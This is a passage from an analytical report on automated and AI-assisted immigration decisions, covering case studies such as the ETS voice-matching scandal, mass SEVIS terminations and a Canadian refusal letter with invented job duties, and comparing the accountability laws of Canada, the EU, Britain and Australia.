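The system can also correctly match an applicant to a record that contains errors. The European Parliamentary Research Service found data quality problems in the EU's information systems and questioned whether some of the stored data were relevant to ETIAS. Unlike mistaken identity, an error in the record can pass the Central Unit's check, because the record does belong to the applicant.

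The Entry/Exit System is a likely source of such faults. ETIAS will use it to identify people who have overstayed, which requires a record of both entry and exit. UA.News reports that some countries switched the system off at busy times in the summer of 2026 because of long queues. If a family's arrival in Lisbon is recorded but its departure from another airport is not, the family may appear to have overstayed. Missing exits for 0.1% of about 115 million entries would create about 115,000 apparent overstays.

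Duplicate records could have the same effect if the system stores a traveller's entry under one profile and her exit under another. In October 2026, airports and airlines asked for measures to prevent duplicate profiles, according to CAPA's *ACI EUROPE and A4E call for 'immediate' EES operational changes* (2026). They were mainly worried about queues and did not say how many duplicates exist.

Biometric Update's *EU plans new digital travel app as part of new system* reports that eu-LISA, the EU agency that runs the system, has replaced the first consortium it hired for the back-end and is suing it. The agency says the consortium "missed all milestones". The article also reports that officials have turned off the biometric requirements at many crossings. Without fingerprints or face images, identification relies more on the passport, so a traveller who renews hers is harder to match to her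 earlier record.

None of this establishes how many people ETIAS will wrongly stop. The EU could find out before launch by running the software on real entry records without acting on the results, then having staff investigate a random sample of the matches.

Frontex warned in a March 2026 report that the risk of not having the required data protection assessment ready had grown, and it blamed the Commission for not issuing legal guidance in 2024, when it was due. According to Statewatch, eu-LISA has said that ETIAS may use AI. Statewatch reads one of the agency's reports as allowing AI to handle the whole decision to treat someone as a risk. That would be hard to reconcile with the ban on automatic decisions based on risk indicators, so AI would more plausibly be used to choose the indicators or rank the cases.

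### The American plan of June 2026

In June 2026 Markwayne Mullin, the US homeland security secretary, told a House subcommittee that his department would deploy its first automated system for immigration applications within 30 days. IANS's *US plans AI push for visa processing* (2026) reports that the system would start with the backlog in Deferred Action for Childhood Arrivals, a programme that protects from deportation people who came to the United States as children.

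Mullin promised to deploy a system by late July, but his promise alone doesn't show that it went into use. His remarks also don't make clear whether software would approve applications or only prepare them for officers. The first system was for people already in the country, although the headline mentions visas. Consular officers in a different department decide visa applications made abroad.

One fairly modest proposal of his was a form that applicants could not submit until they had filled it in correctly. Software can do this well if "correctly" means that every field is complete and the dates agree, but it can't determine whether a plausible answer is true. A form that wrongly rejects an unusual but honest answer could also prevent someone from applying at all, and that error would not appear in the refusal statistics.

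Mullin also said that the department already knew many of the seasonal farm workers because they come back every year. Their records make them better candidates for automated approval than first-time visitors. But he told the subcommittee in the same hearing that staff were re-vetting many people whom the previous administration had approved. As with Canada's revalidations, faster approvals don't remove this work and may increase it.

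### Why full automation clusters in travel authorisations

Canada rejected 0.9% of travel authorisation applicants, but it has recently refused about half of visitor visa applications. Software that approved every travel authorisation would have matched more than 99% of the final decisions, so high accuracy is weak evidence that the rules are good at finding the few people Canada wants to stop.

Because few applicants are refused, using officers to find them is also expensive. At the American rate of $135 an hour, half an hour on each of the 11.5 million applications would have cost about $776 million. If officers had stopped all 38,788 people whom Canada later turned back at the border, that would be about $20,000 per person, or about $3,300 at five minutes per application. Border officers caught these people anyway, so even the lower figure may be too much to pay.

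The checks in these systems also have answers that software can look up, such as whether a database lists a passport as stolen, though the database may be wrong. Whether a visitor will go home has to be predicted. Travel authorisations mostly avoid that prediction because the government has already made it for a whole nationality by exempting its citizens from visas. ETIAS reintroduces part of it through risk indicators based on overstaying.

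Mistakenly refusing a travel authorisation is easier to tolerate when the traveller can still apply for a visa, as in the American system. If the mistake is an approval, a border officer can still turn the traveller away. A visa refusal leaves fewer options, since the applicant is already using the route meant for a full examination of her circumstances.

The low refusal rate therefore depends heavily on who is allowed to apply. The Nairobi shopkeeper can't normally use Canada's automated system because Kenyans need a visa. If Canada exempted them, software could approve her without assessing her savings or her ties at home, even though her risk of overstaying would be the same.

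Governments can also correct a mistake by changing the list of nationalities. About a million Mexicans applied for Canada's travel authorisation during the evaluation period, 9% of all applicants. In 2024 Canada began requiring visas from some Mexicans, which moved many honest travellers from a process that approved nearly everyone to one in which they had to satisfy an officer that they would leave.

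## Case reports of mass errors and machine-generated errors

ETIAS is not yet running, but software that matches voices or names has already helped to end thousands of people's permission to stay in Britain and the United States, in some cases wrongly. Those two cases are well documented. Newer reports from Canada and Britain concern generative AI. Most of the people affected were already in the country or were claiming asylum, so these cases are indirect evidence about visa applications.

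### Voice matching in British English tests

From 2011, most applicants for British student visas had to pass an approved English test. One was the TOEIC, owned by the American organisation Educational Testing Service (ETS) but held at private centres. In February 2014 the BBC programme *Panorama* broadcast undercover footage of staff letting stand-ins take the speaking test for candidates. The Home Office asked ETS to find out who else had cheated.

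ETS ran its recordings through software that looked for the same voice in tests taken under different names, since such a voice probably belonged to a paid stand-in. Two trained listeners then checked each match independently. The National Audit Office's *Investigation into the response to cheating in English language tests* (2019) reports that the software flagged 58,464 of 66,471 tests, or 88%. The listeners confirmed 33,735 of these matches and had at least some doubt about the other 24,729. ETS eventually classed 33,663 of the tests taken in Britain as "invalid", meaning it was certain of cheating, and 22,476 as "questionable". It cleared 2,222.

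The Home Office cancelled or refused permission to stay in over 40,000 cases, according to the High Court's judgment in *Hossain & Ors v The Home Office* (2026). The Home Office told people with invalid results to leave immediately and did not let them retake the test. People with questionable results could keep their visas but had to pass another test to extend them.

Many candidates undoubtedly cheated. Prosecutors had secured 25 convictions by April 2019, and 92% of the invalid tests had the scores of fluent speakers. The dispute is about how many honest candidates ETS marked as cheats.

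ETS had never used voice recognition on this test before, and it ran no pilot and used no control group. It could have tried the method on recordings of people known to have sat their own tests and counted the false matches. Five civil servants visited ETS in 2014 and listened to a few recordings, but none was an expert in the technology. The Home Office then revoked visas for two years before it asked an expert how reliable the matches were.

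By then, an expert for the National Union of Students had suggested that the software could be wrong about 1% to 20% of recordings and the listeners up to 30% of the time, so up to 2,000 people might be innocent. The Home Office's expert put the share of mistakes well below 1%, or fewer than 350 people. He started from a 2% error rate in a pilot on another ETS test and reasoned that listeners who had rejected 42% of the matches would have removed most of the software's mistakes. Neither expert knew which software ETS had used or how accurate its listeners were.

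The listeners may have rejected 42% of the software's matches because they were very cautious, or because the software was wrong far more often than in the pilot. If only 2% of the matches were wrong, most of those they rejected must have been correct. If the listeners had let through 30% of wrong matches, for example, they would have confirmed about 350 wrong matches at a 2% software error rate and about 3,500 at a 20% rate. Working out the value of the human check therefore requires knowing how often the software was wrong.

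The Upper Tribunal in *DK and RK* (2022) accepted that perhaps 1% of the results, or possibly 3%, were false positives. At those rates, about 340 to 1,000 of the invalid British tests would be false positives. The tribunal thought the voice evidence "overwhelmingly reliable", though not conclusive.

An average error rate also hides differences between test centres. Suppose the process wrongly marks 1% of honest tests as invalid and catches 80% of those taken by stand-ins. At a centre where stand-ins took 900 of 1,000 tests, it would mark 720 tests invalid correctly and one wrongly. At a centre where they took only 20 of 1,000, it would mark 16 correctly and about 10 wrongly. An accusation against someone tested at a mostly honest centre therefore needs much stronger supporting evidence.

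ETS also reclassified some results to fit the pattern at each centre. Its lists suggest that it marked 462 more tests as invalid than the listeners had confirmed. If so, some candidates may have lost their visas because of where they took the test, although no two listeners had recognised a stand-in's voice.

The National Audit Office found other anomalies that the Home Office had not investigated. A hundred invalid speaking tests had scores too low for study in Britain, which is odd if a paid stand-in took them. ETS had also cleared only 93 people with the highest fluency, fewer than results from similar tests would suggest. ETS may therefore have flagged some honest candidates with excellent English.

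### A correct voice match and the wrong person

Even a perfect voice match shows only that one person spoke in several tests. Someone still has to link the recording to the right candidate and show that that candidate took part in the fraud. The recordings no longer carried their original time, date and location stamps, so experts could not fully check the link. One student was told by letter that he had taken his test in Leicester, although he had bank records placing him in London that day. Officials replied that this did not prove his innocence, because a stand-in could have taken the test for him.

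The Upper Tribunal's *Varkey & Joseph* (2024) describes how a test centre could implicate a candidate who knew nothing of the fraud. The centre could run the test in two rooms at once, with candidates in one and stand-ins hidden in the other, and send ETS only the stand-ins' answers. The candidate would notice nothing wrong and would later find a stranger's voice on her recording. The tribunal considered this possible but not probable, because centres mostly used simpler methods that required the candidate's cooperation. Better voice recognition would not have protected such a candidate, because the match would be correct.

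Possible mistakes came to light mainly because people appealed. By March 2019 individuals with a flagged test had won 3,714 first-level appeals and the Home Office had won 5,563. Some individuals won on grounds such as family life, so their 40% success rate is not an error rate. The Home Office analysed only the first 385 appeals it lost. Judges had found the person innocent in 17% of those and cheating unproven in 57%. Other people may never have had a proper chance to appeal. At least 11,356 people with flagged tests had left Britain, including 2,468 who were forcibly removed, though some may have left for other reasons.

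The courts' view of the evidence also changed. In 2016 a tribunal found "multiple frailties" in it and held only by a narrow margin that the accused had a case to answer. In 2019 a cross-party group of MPs called the evidence "confused, misleading, incomplete and unsafe", according to EIN's *New decision departs from SM and Qadir* (2022). By 2022 the tribunal had fuller evidence and considered it "amply sufficient" unless the accused had a credible answer.

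Uncertainty about the error rate does not excuse the Home Office's failure to look for mistakes. Parliament's Public Accounts Committee wrote in *English language tests for overseas students* that it was "staggered" by how little regard the department had for the effect on innocent people.

Some cases were still in court in 2026. In June the High Court stopped the Home Office from again alleging fraud against two men who had won their appeals years earlier. Under the Home Office's *Educational Testing Service (ETS): casework instructions* (2026), someone in Britain who is found by a tribunal not to have cheated usually gets six months' permission to stay and then has to apply again or leave.

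### Student records in the United States

In March 2025 US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) began checking foreign students against a federal database of crime-related information. A team of 10 to 20 employees ran the names of 1.3 million students through the database, an official said at a court hearing reported by Bloomberg Tax. The search produced about 16,000 matches, according to the American Institute of Physics. Removing false matches left about 6,400, so roughly 60% of the original matches were wrong.

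That check was useful, but it showed only whether the database entry belonged to the student. An entry could concern a traffic offence or a charge prosecutors had dropped, as Michigan Public's *Minor infractions lead to big problems for international students* (2025) reports. Someone still had to read each entry and decide whether it justified any action.

ICE sent the names to the State Department. Reason quotes a federal judge's finding that the department took about fifteen minutes to decide that ICE should terminate every listed student's record in SEVIS, the database that tracks foreign students. That is about seven students per second for 6,400 names. At the *Patel v. Lyons evidentiary hearing* (2025), another judge summed up the emails between the agencies as "here are the people" and "get rid of them all".

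The State Department revoked more than 3,000 visas, and ICE terminated thousands of SEVIS records. One student, Ms Bushireddy, suspected the reason was a shoplifting charge that a court had dismissed two years earlier. Her notice did not identify the record, according to an opinion from the US District Court for the District of Columbia. Four students in Michigan had never been charged with or convicted of a crime in the United States, according to the Immigration Policy Tracking Project. The reason entered in their records was that a criminal records check had identified them "and/or" that they had lost their visas. This wording is hard for a student to contest because it leaves open which of the two happened.

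The errors became public quickly because students across the country sued and the government had to explain the process in court. The government later reactivated the records. AIP reports that the mass terminations have not resumed, although the State Department revoked 8,000 student visas during 2025, mostly over encounters with police.

The software in this case only searched for names, and officials chose to treat a match as sufficient. A written rule that ignored dismissed charges and minor traffic offences would probably have protected more students than the State Department's approval did, provided the database recorded outcomes accurately. When the legal test is clear, a carefully written rule can be safer than a person who approves a list without reading it.

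### Invented job duties in a Canadian refusal

Kémy Adé has a doctorate in the immunology of ageing and was working as a researcher at McMaster University when she applied for permanent residence in Canada. IRCC refused her because her duties did not match the Canadian work experience she was claiming. The refusal letter listed duties including wiring control circuits and building robot panels, which she had never done or described in her application, as the Jamaica Gleaner (2026) recounts from the Toronto Star's original report.

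The letter also disclosed that IRCC had used generative AI to support processing of the application, and that an officer had reviewed it (Moving2Canada, 2026). The Star believed this was the first time the department had explicitly mentioned generative AI in a refusal, as quoted by haroldbasset on the technology site Slashdot in *Canada's Immigration Rejected Applicant Based On AI-Invented Job Duties*. IRCC has continued to tell reporters that officers may not use generative AI to decide applications. That is compatible with the letter only if "processing" excludes work that the officer then relies on to decide.

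The most common explanation is that the AI hallucinated, meaning it produced a fluent statement with no basis in the file. Immigration lawyer Zeynab Ziaie compared the case to ChatGPT's hallucinations in comments reported by Peoples Gazette (2026). But Moving2Canada reports that the refusal used a completely different occupation code from the one in the application. If someone had entered the wrong code, or the software had retrieved text from another file, the duties could be an accurate description of the wrong job. Telling these explanations apart would require the source text, the AI's output and a record of what the officer changed.

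Whatever the cause, the human review failed at an easy task. An officer who compared the duties in the letter with those in the application would have seen the mistake in seconds. Missing it is stronger evidence of weak review than a disputed forecast would be, because an officer can tell immunology from electrical work without predicting anything.

The mistake was also unusually easy for the applicant to find, because the letter gave specific facts that were absurd. She might have blamed her own paperwork if the letter had wrongly stated that she was three months short of the required experience, and she might never have suspected an invented fact if it had stated only that her experience was insufficient. Giving specific reasons can therefore make a department look worse and its errors easier to correct.

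The same kind of mistake could occur in a visitor visa application. If a summary of the Nairobi shopkeeper's file gave another applicant's bank balance, an officer might refuse her for lack of funds. Ziaie told Jagannathan that internal IRCC figures suggest officers spend under two minutes on each temporary resident application. An officer working at that speed would have little time to open the bank statements.

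### Summaries of asylum interviews

In 2024, Britain's Home Office tested a language model on a similar task, summarising interviews with asylum seekers, and measured how often the model failed. The interview transcripts can exceed 50 pages. The Home Office's *Evaluation of AI trials in the asylum decision making process* (2025) compares caseworkers who had the summaries with others who did not.

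Technical specialists read every summary before caseworkers could use it. They found that 9% were inaccurate or left out information, and removed those from the pilot. Not all of these faults would have changed a decision, since a wrong date, for example, can have no bearing on the claim.

Caseworkers who used the summary tool took an average of 23 minutes (32%) less to review a transcript, which implies about 72 minutes without a summary and 49 with one. A separate tool that searched for country information saved 37 minutes in different offices. The Home Office's earlier figure of up to an hour per case is presumably the sum of the two savings, although neither pilot tested the tools together.

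The 23-minute saving also excludes the specialists' time. If a specialist needed more than 23 minutes to compare a summary with its transcript, checking every summary would take more staff time than the tool saved. Without that check, about 90 of every 1,000 caseworkers would start from a faulty summary and have to find the fault themselves. The summaries did not show where in the transcript each statement came from, because the designers wanted to keep the pilot simple.

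Removing the faulty summaries also limits the finding that the tool did not affect the quality of decisions. Reviewers upheld a similar share of decisions in both groups, but caseworkers saw only summaries that had passed the check, so the pilot could not test what happens when a caseworker relies on a faulty one.

Its numbers were also small. Participants logged 334 cases with the tool and 95 without it, and reviewers checked only a sample. Even if they had checked all 429 cases and upheld about 90% of the decisions, chance alone could have produced a gap of nearly 7 percentage points between the groups. None of the caseworkers interviewed thought the summary had influenced a decision. But in the experiments on algorithmic advice, people were poor judges of how far to trust it.

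The evaluation reports that 23% of the caseworkers surveyed were not fully confident in the summaries that passed, but only 26 people answered the survey, so this was about six people. Their doubts don't show that the summaries were wrong, and might have helped if they led caseworkers to check the transcript.

Open Rights Group's *Automating the Hostile Environment* (2026) criticises the Home Office for not breaking down the faulty summaries by nationality or language. As with the agreement rates for Canada's tools, the average could hide a much higher rate of faulty summaries for a small group, such as speakers of a language that the model or interpreter handled badly.

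The pilot used a model from 2024, so its 9% figure is weak evidence of how accurate current models would be. Summaries may still be hard to check. In April 2026 a member of Parliament asked how the Home Office would keep faulty summaries from reaching caseworkers. The minister's written answer, *Asylum* (Norris, 2026), cites the "human in the loop" principle and the fact that the tool cannot decide a claim, but neither ensures that the caseworker opens the transcript.

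### Applying these cases to visas

The English-test case is the closest to ordinary visa work, because the test was a condition for many visas and some of the refusals concerned people applying from abroad. People in the other cases had different things at stake. A student who loses her status halfway through a degree may lose her fees and her home, while a tourist refused a visa may lose a holiday. A government should therefore require stronger evidence to cancel someone's permission than to refuse a short visit, because a mistaken cancellation does more harm.

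The weakness in the human checks applies more directly to visa assessment. ETS's listeners decided whether two voices matched, and ICE's staff decided whether a record belonged to a student. Neither group had to decide whether the person deserved to lose her visa. A visa officer could check a fraud flag just as narrowly. Suppose the shopkeeper's application contains a phone number from an earlier forged application. The officer can confirm that the numbers match, but the number might belong to a travel agent who handles hundreds of honest applications. The officer needs to find out why it appears in both files.

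Mass errors may also take longer to discover in visa work. Universities and lawyers in the United States saw many terminated records within weeks and could compare them. Applicants abroad usually see only their own refusals, and many don't apply again. In the earlier example of the misread bank statements, the 7,200 customers might never learn that they shared a problem. The department could notice the pattern more easily, but only if it looked for sudden rises in refusals among similar applications.

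### Errors without a denominator

A case report can show that an error is possible and how it got past the people checking, but calculating an error rate also requires the number of cases in which the error could have happened. One known refusal with false job duties would be a rate of 2% if IRCC had used generative AI in 50 refusals, and 0.002% if in 50,000. Either figure could be too low, because other applicants may not have recognised an error or contacted a newspaper.

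Publicity also makes it hard to compare software with officers, because reporters are more likely to write about an AI that mistakes an immunologist for an electrician than about an officer who overlooks an employer's letter. British inspectors disputed 7% and 11% of the refusals in their two samples of officers' decisions. Most of those cases were never reported in the news and shared no fault that would have led to a public inquiry.

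The 9% from the asylum pilot is a real error rate because specialists checked every summary, including those that nobody had complained about. IRCC could measure the error rate of refusal letters prepared with generative AI by checking every stated fact in a random sample of them against the applications. If it found no false facts in 300 letters, the true share of letters containing a false fact would probably be below 1%. IRCC would need a matching sample of letters written without AI to find out whether officers make fewer errors.

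## Who must answer for a decision: the legal rules

An IRCC officer reviewed the refusal letter that wrongly credited an immunologist with building robot panels, so by the department's account that officer is responsible for the refusal. The managers who chose the software and decided how much time officers had to check its output may have contributed more to the mistake. The law has to settle who must explain such a decision to the applicant, who can correct it and who pays for the harm. Canada, the European Union, Britain and Australia have quite different rules on this.

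### Canada's statute and directive

Section 186.1 of Canada's *Immigration and Refugee Protection Act* (2001) lets the immigration minister use an automated system to make a decision. An officer may do the same if the minister has made the system available. Parliament added the section in 2015. It covers both grants and refusals, and requires neither an explanation nor a human check. IRCC's rule against automated refusals is therefore a policy that a later minister could drop without asking Parliament.

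The Act also allows the government to set standards for these systems by regulation, but the detailed safeguards come from the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, which applies to most federal departments. It makes a senior official, normally the assistant deputy minister in charge of the programme, responsible for each system. The department answers a risk questionnaire, and the score puts the system at one of four levels. These were the main duties in the 2023 version:

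| Level | Expected effect on people | Who may make the final decision | Expert review | Explanation | Special approval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| I | Little or none | Software | None | General, published | None |
| II | Moderate, likely reversible | Software | One expert | To each person refused | None |
| III | High, hard to reverse | A person | One expert | To each person refused | Head of the department |
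| IV | Very high, irreversible | A person | Two experts | To each person refused | Treasury Board |

IRCC put its visitor visa model at level II, where the directive would have let software issue refusals as well as approvals. The important boundary is between levels II and III, and the department's own answers to a questionnaire determine which side a system falls on. Expert review is only a partial check on those answers, because the 2023 text called for reviewers to examine the system and did not mention the questionnaire.

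The Government of Canada's consultation draft, *Text changes to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024), would have required reviewers to examine the questionnaire too. It would also have required departments to record each time a person overrode the software, and to tell refused applicants how officers had used its output. Applicants in an officer-assisted system particularly need to know how the output was used, because otherwise they can't tell whether they are disputing an officer's judgement or the software's output. The government amended the directive in June 2025, but its *Progress on AI in government* describes the changes only in general terms, as more transparency, stronger senior accountability and better monitoring.

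Under the Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, the directive covers software that gives an officer a score, a summary or information from several sources, even if the officer makes the final decision. It does not cover software that applies a clear legal rule, such as a minimum age. Chinook seems to be the kind of software the directive covers, but officers have used it since 2018, and the directive applies only to systems that departments developed, bought or significantly modified after April 2020.

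If a department breaks the directive, the Treasury Board can take measures against the department or its staff, but the applicant gets nothing from this. She can ask a court to review her refusal, but *Fair process* (2025), a Canadian thesis, argues that courts have struggled to judge whether automated immigration procedures are fair. It recommends writing the safeguards into the immigration Act, where a minister could not remove them by changing a policy.

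### When a score counts as the decision in Europe

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people a right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal effects for them or affects them about as seriously. This right works as a prohibition, with exceptions for contracts, explicit consent and decisions that a law authorises with suitable safeguards. Granting a visa has legal effects, as refusing one does, so the article appears to cover even systems that automate only approvals. A Schengen country that wanted software to approve visas would probably need a law permitting it.

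An authority can't avoid the prohibition by adding a person who does nothing. The Dutch data protection regulator's *Consultation Meaningful Human Intervention* (2025) quotes European guidelines that bar "fabricating human involvement". Under the regulator's final guidance, the person should consider all relevant factors, including those the algorithm left out, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Dutch Data Protection Authority released whitepaper on meaningful human intervention*. Canada's visitor visa model would probably fail that test on eligibility, because IRCC tells officers not to reassess eligibility in the simplest cases unless something new turns up.

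Software that only advises is the harder case. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, gave a lender negative information about a woman known as OQ, and the lender refused her a loan. She asked what data SCHUFA held and how it had worked out her score. The agency described its method in broad terms but withheld the factors and their weights as trade secrets. It added that its clients made the actual decisions.

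In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), the Court of Justice of the European Union held that producing a credit score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The court was worried about a gap in protection. If only the lender's refusal counted as a decision, SCHUFA, the agency that produced the score, would have no duty to explain it, and the lender could not do so because it did not know how SCHUFA had calculated the score.

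The same gap can arise within a single visa department. Canada's officers do not learn the visitor visa model's rules, so they can't explain why it did not approve an application. The ruling suggests that a Schengen consulate that worked this way could not rely on the officer's signature alone. Someone who understood the model might have to explain its part in the refusal.

It is less clear how much influence a visa score would need to fall under Article 22. The CJEU relied on a finding that banks refused the loan in almost all cases where the score was too low. Croydon's officers refused about half of the applications that the streaming tool rated red, so a similar tool at a Schengen consulate might escape Article 22. But a refusal rate does not measure how far officers followed the rating. To show that officers drew strongly on a score, an applicant would need something like a blind comparison,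 which only the department could run.

The CJEU has said that where a national law does authorise automated decisions, the safeguards must let the applicant reach a human, give her side and challenge the result, and the authority must take steps to reduce errors and prevent discrimination. In a later credit case, the court ruled that the person must receive an explanation she can understand. Hogan Lovells notes that a complex description of the algorithm is not enough. For the Nairobi shopkeeper, "your bank balance was below the level we expected for a three-week stay" would be more useful than the full decision tree.

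### The passenger-data ruling

The CJEU has also considered what a human check must involve. Under an EU directive, airlines send passenger records to national police units, which compare them with databases and with preset criteria for terrorism and serious crime. The court upheld this system in 2022 but limited it to what was strictly necessary, according to its press release, *Judgment of the Court in Case C-817/19* (2022).

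*Mass surveillance of external travellers may go on, says EU's highest court* (2022), by the digital rights network EDRi, reports that five out of six people the software flagged were wrongly identified. The EU's highest court accepted the system partly because a person must review every match. According to the legal blog Verfassungsblog (2023), countries must give these reviewers clear and precise rules, and the court wanted reliable records of what they did.

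Reviewers can greatly reduce the share of wrong matches here. Of every six people flagged, one is a correct match and five are not. If reviewers clear 80% of the wrong matches and keep the correct one, half of the people still flagged are correct matches, up from a sixth. The other half are innocent people still under suspicion, so review alone does not make a poor matching system accurate.

The ruling also bars systems that change their own criteria without human review, as *A Directive altered beyond recognition* explains. Canada's learned rules would meet that condition because staff must approve them, and a language model that nobody retrains might meet it too. But leaving a model unchanged does not address the court's second objection, that opaque AI can make it impossible to know why a program produced a match, which would deprive people of an effective way to challenge it.

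The judgment concerns airline data rather than visas, but ETIAS checks travellers against databases and risk indicators in much the same way. A court reviewing ETIAS would probably start from this ruling.

### The AI Act's later deadline

The EU's AI Act classes AI as high-risk if it helps authorities examine visa applications or assesses the risk a traveller poses. Developers must manage risks, keep logs and test accuracy. Authorities that use these systems must assign competent people to oversee them, and those people should be aware of automation bias. Article 86 gives people a right to an explanation of individual decisions (Homo Digitalis, 2025). It can apply where an official decides with the help of a high-risk system, so it would cover officer-assisted designs that fall outside Article 22 of the GDPR.

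These duties were due to start in August 2026, but an amending law that came into force on 27 July 2026 postponed most of the duties for visa tools to 2 December 2027, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. A visitor refused in 2026 therefore can't rely on the postponed duties. Older systems may have longer, because the Act as adopted in 2024 gave public authorities until August 2030 to bring existing high-risk systems into line, and until the end of 2030 for AI inside the EU's large border databases.

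The Act may also fail to cover some of the tools that immigration departments use. Its definition of AI is not meant to include systems that only carry out rules written by people. A European version of CARS might therefore fall outside the Act, while Canada's decision tree, which software derived from past cases, would probably fall inside it. A bad rule that sends an applicant's file to the slow queue does the same harm whether a person or software wrote it. Canada's directive handles this better because it covers both kinds of system.

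### Britain's move from prohibition to safeguards

After leaving the EU, Britain kept Article 22 in its own version of the GDPR. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced it with Articles 22A to 22D, which took effect on 5 February 2026 and do not apply to earlier decisions. Erskine-Fox's *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world* describes the change as a move from a ban with exceptions to permission with safeguards. Organisations must tell people about significant automated decisions and let them respond, contest the result and ask for a human to intervene.

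The old, much stricter rules still apply to special category data, which includes health records, ethnic origin and biometric data used to identify someone. This could matter a lot for visas, because applicants give fingerprints and may have to send medical certificates. A fully automated refusal based even partly on a fingerprint match would need either explicit consent or both a legal basis and a substantial public interest. A decision based only on income and travel history would face fewer restrictions.

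*What are the ADM safeguards?*, guidance from the ICO, Britain's data protection regulator, distinguishes human involvement during a decision from human intervention after it. If an officer is meaningfully involved from the start, the new articles on automated decision-making do not apply. If not, the applicant can ask for a review afterwards, and the reviewer must be able to change the result.

Relying on review after a decision puts more of the work on applicants, who have to request it. Among refused family visitors, 14% reapplied. Requesting a review might be cheaper and easier than reapplying, but if only the same share of wrongly refused applicants requested one, even perfect reviewers would leave 86% of the wrong refusals uncorrected.

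Much also depends on what counts as "meaningful" involvement by an officer. Kennedys' *The UK DUA Act's Reform Pillars* advises organisations to watch for regulations that define the term. Ministers will make any such regulations, so the government that runs the visa system can influence how much an officer must do for a decision not to count as automated.

### Whose decision is it in Australia?

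Section 495A of Australia's Migration Act 1958 lets the minister arrange for computer programs to make decisions, and the law treats those decisions as the minister's own. New Zealand has a similar rule but attributes the decision to an immigration officer. Under the Australian rule, an applicant always has someone to sue, even though the minister will not have seen her file.

Under section 495B, the minister may replace a computer's decision with one that is better for the applicant if the program was not functioning correctly, but has no duty to consider doing so. This power seems unlikely to cover the worst correlated errors. If a programmer writes a rule that misreads one bank's statements and the computer applies it exactly as written, the department could argue that the program worked correctly. The applicant would then need another way to challenge the decision, such as an appeal to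 a tribunal if she has that right.

A tax case, *Pintarich v Deputy Commissioner of Taxation* (2018), shows why Australia needed a rule about who counts as having made a decision. Mr Pintarich owed tax and interest. An official used a computer template to produce a letter, which the tax office sent him. It asked for a lump sum of about A$839,000 that appeared to include the interest. He borrowed money to pay it. The office later said the letter was a mistake and he still owed interest.

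The Full Federal Court held, by two to one, that the office had made no decision to waive the interest. A decision normally requires both a mental process of reaching a conclusion and an outward expression of that conclusion, and the official had never concluded that the interest should be waived. Justice Kerr dissented, saying that the legal concept of a decision had to adapt to agencies' reliance on automated systems and that people should be able to rely on what an agency tells them.

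For visas, section 495A avoids this problem when a program decides under the minister's arrangement. A partly automated refusal could be more open to challenge if software drafts the letter and an officer sends it without reading the file. The officer has not reached a conclusion, and the department may not have authorised the software to reach one. The shopkeeper could then argue that she is still waiting for a decision, but by the same reasoning an applicant who received a grant letter this way might have no visa. Full automation would therefore have the clearer legal footing, even if the officer was included to protect the applicant.

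Reform has moved slowly since a royal commission reported on Robodebt in 2023. That scheme used automated income calculations to raise unlawful debts against welfare recipients. The commission recommended a consistent legal framework for automated decisions, with clear ways to seek review, plain-language explanations and published rules that outside experts could examine. The Attorney-General's Department consulted on such a framework in November 2024. A narrower change to privacy law is due to start on 10 December 2026. Agencies will have to describe in their privacy policies the kinds of significant decisions that computers make or substantially assist, but they won't have to tell an applicant what the computer did in their case.

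### Who pays for a mistake

| | Who must explain | Who can correct | Who pays if the decision was unlawful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canada | The department, under its directive | An officer, or a court that sends the case back | Mostly the applicant; the directive provides no compensation |
| European Union | The authority, and possibly whoever produced a decisive score | A person at the authority, or a court | The authority or scorer, if a breach of the GDPR caused damage |
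| United Kingdom | The department | A human reviewer on request, or a court | The department, if a breach of data protection law caused damage |
| Australia | The department, though not always with full reasons | The minister in some cases, or a tribunal or court | Mostly the applicant, who may ask for discretionary compensation |

European and British law come closest to making the institution pay, but the applicant must still prove that the authority broke the law and that the breach harmed her. A false refusal can be lawful. An officer who reasonably puts the shopkeeper's risk of overstaying at 25% may be entitled to refuse her, although she would probably have gone home. No regime covered here compensates her for that, and the selective labels problem means that nobody could identify the people to compensate.

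This gives departments an incentive to refuse too many applicants. A department that counts only its own budget loses nothing from a false refusal, so its refusal threshold falls from the earlier 20% to zero. If it had to refund a $200 fee after each false refusal, the threshold would rise only to about 1%, assuming the same enforcement cost. Officers do not refuse everybody, presumably because law, professional standards and political pressure from families and tourism businesses restrain them. But legal liability adds very little to that restraint, whichever design the department uses.

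### Green's case against relying on human oversight

Most of these regimes depend on a person who can overrule the software. In *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, Green (2022) reviewed 41 laws, proposals, guidance documents and other policies that take this approach. Some restrict decisions made solely by software, some stress that staff may depart from its advice, and the strictest require meaningful human input. He found little evidence to support any of these requirements. Most research suggested that people could not reliably catch an algorithm's mistakes or judge when to override it.

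Green argues that such rules can be worse than ineffective. They let an agency adopt a faulty tool that it could not otherwise defend, by pointing to the person at the end of the process, and the public stops asking whether the tool should exist. If something goes wrong, the agency or its vendor can blame that person, a front-line employee who did not choose the system and may not understand it.

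The Home Office defended its streaming tool by saying that the tool only allocated applications. IRCC tells the public that its officers "remain accountable for outcomes", yet it does not show those officers the visitor visa model's rules. To its credit, IRCC named a director general as the decision-maker for automated eligibility approvals, so a senior manager answers for those. For refusals, where the harm to applicants is greater, the department says the officer is responsible.

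The usual reply to Green is that he has described bad oversight. The EU's data protection supervisor accepts in its guidance (EDPS, 2026) that the value of human oversight depends heavily on its design, and asks for more formal and robust checks where the risk is high. DLA Piper, a law firm, recommends recording and analysing overrides, giving reviewers enough information to challenge the software, and using a second reviewer or a senior manager for high-stakes decisions. These measures are sensible, but recommending them concedes much of Green's point, because a department can satisfy a rule that "a human must decide" without adopting any of them. Green would also want evidence that they work before the tool goes live.

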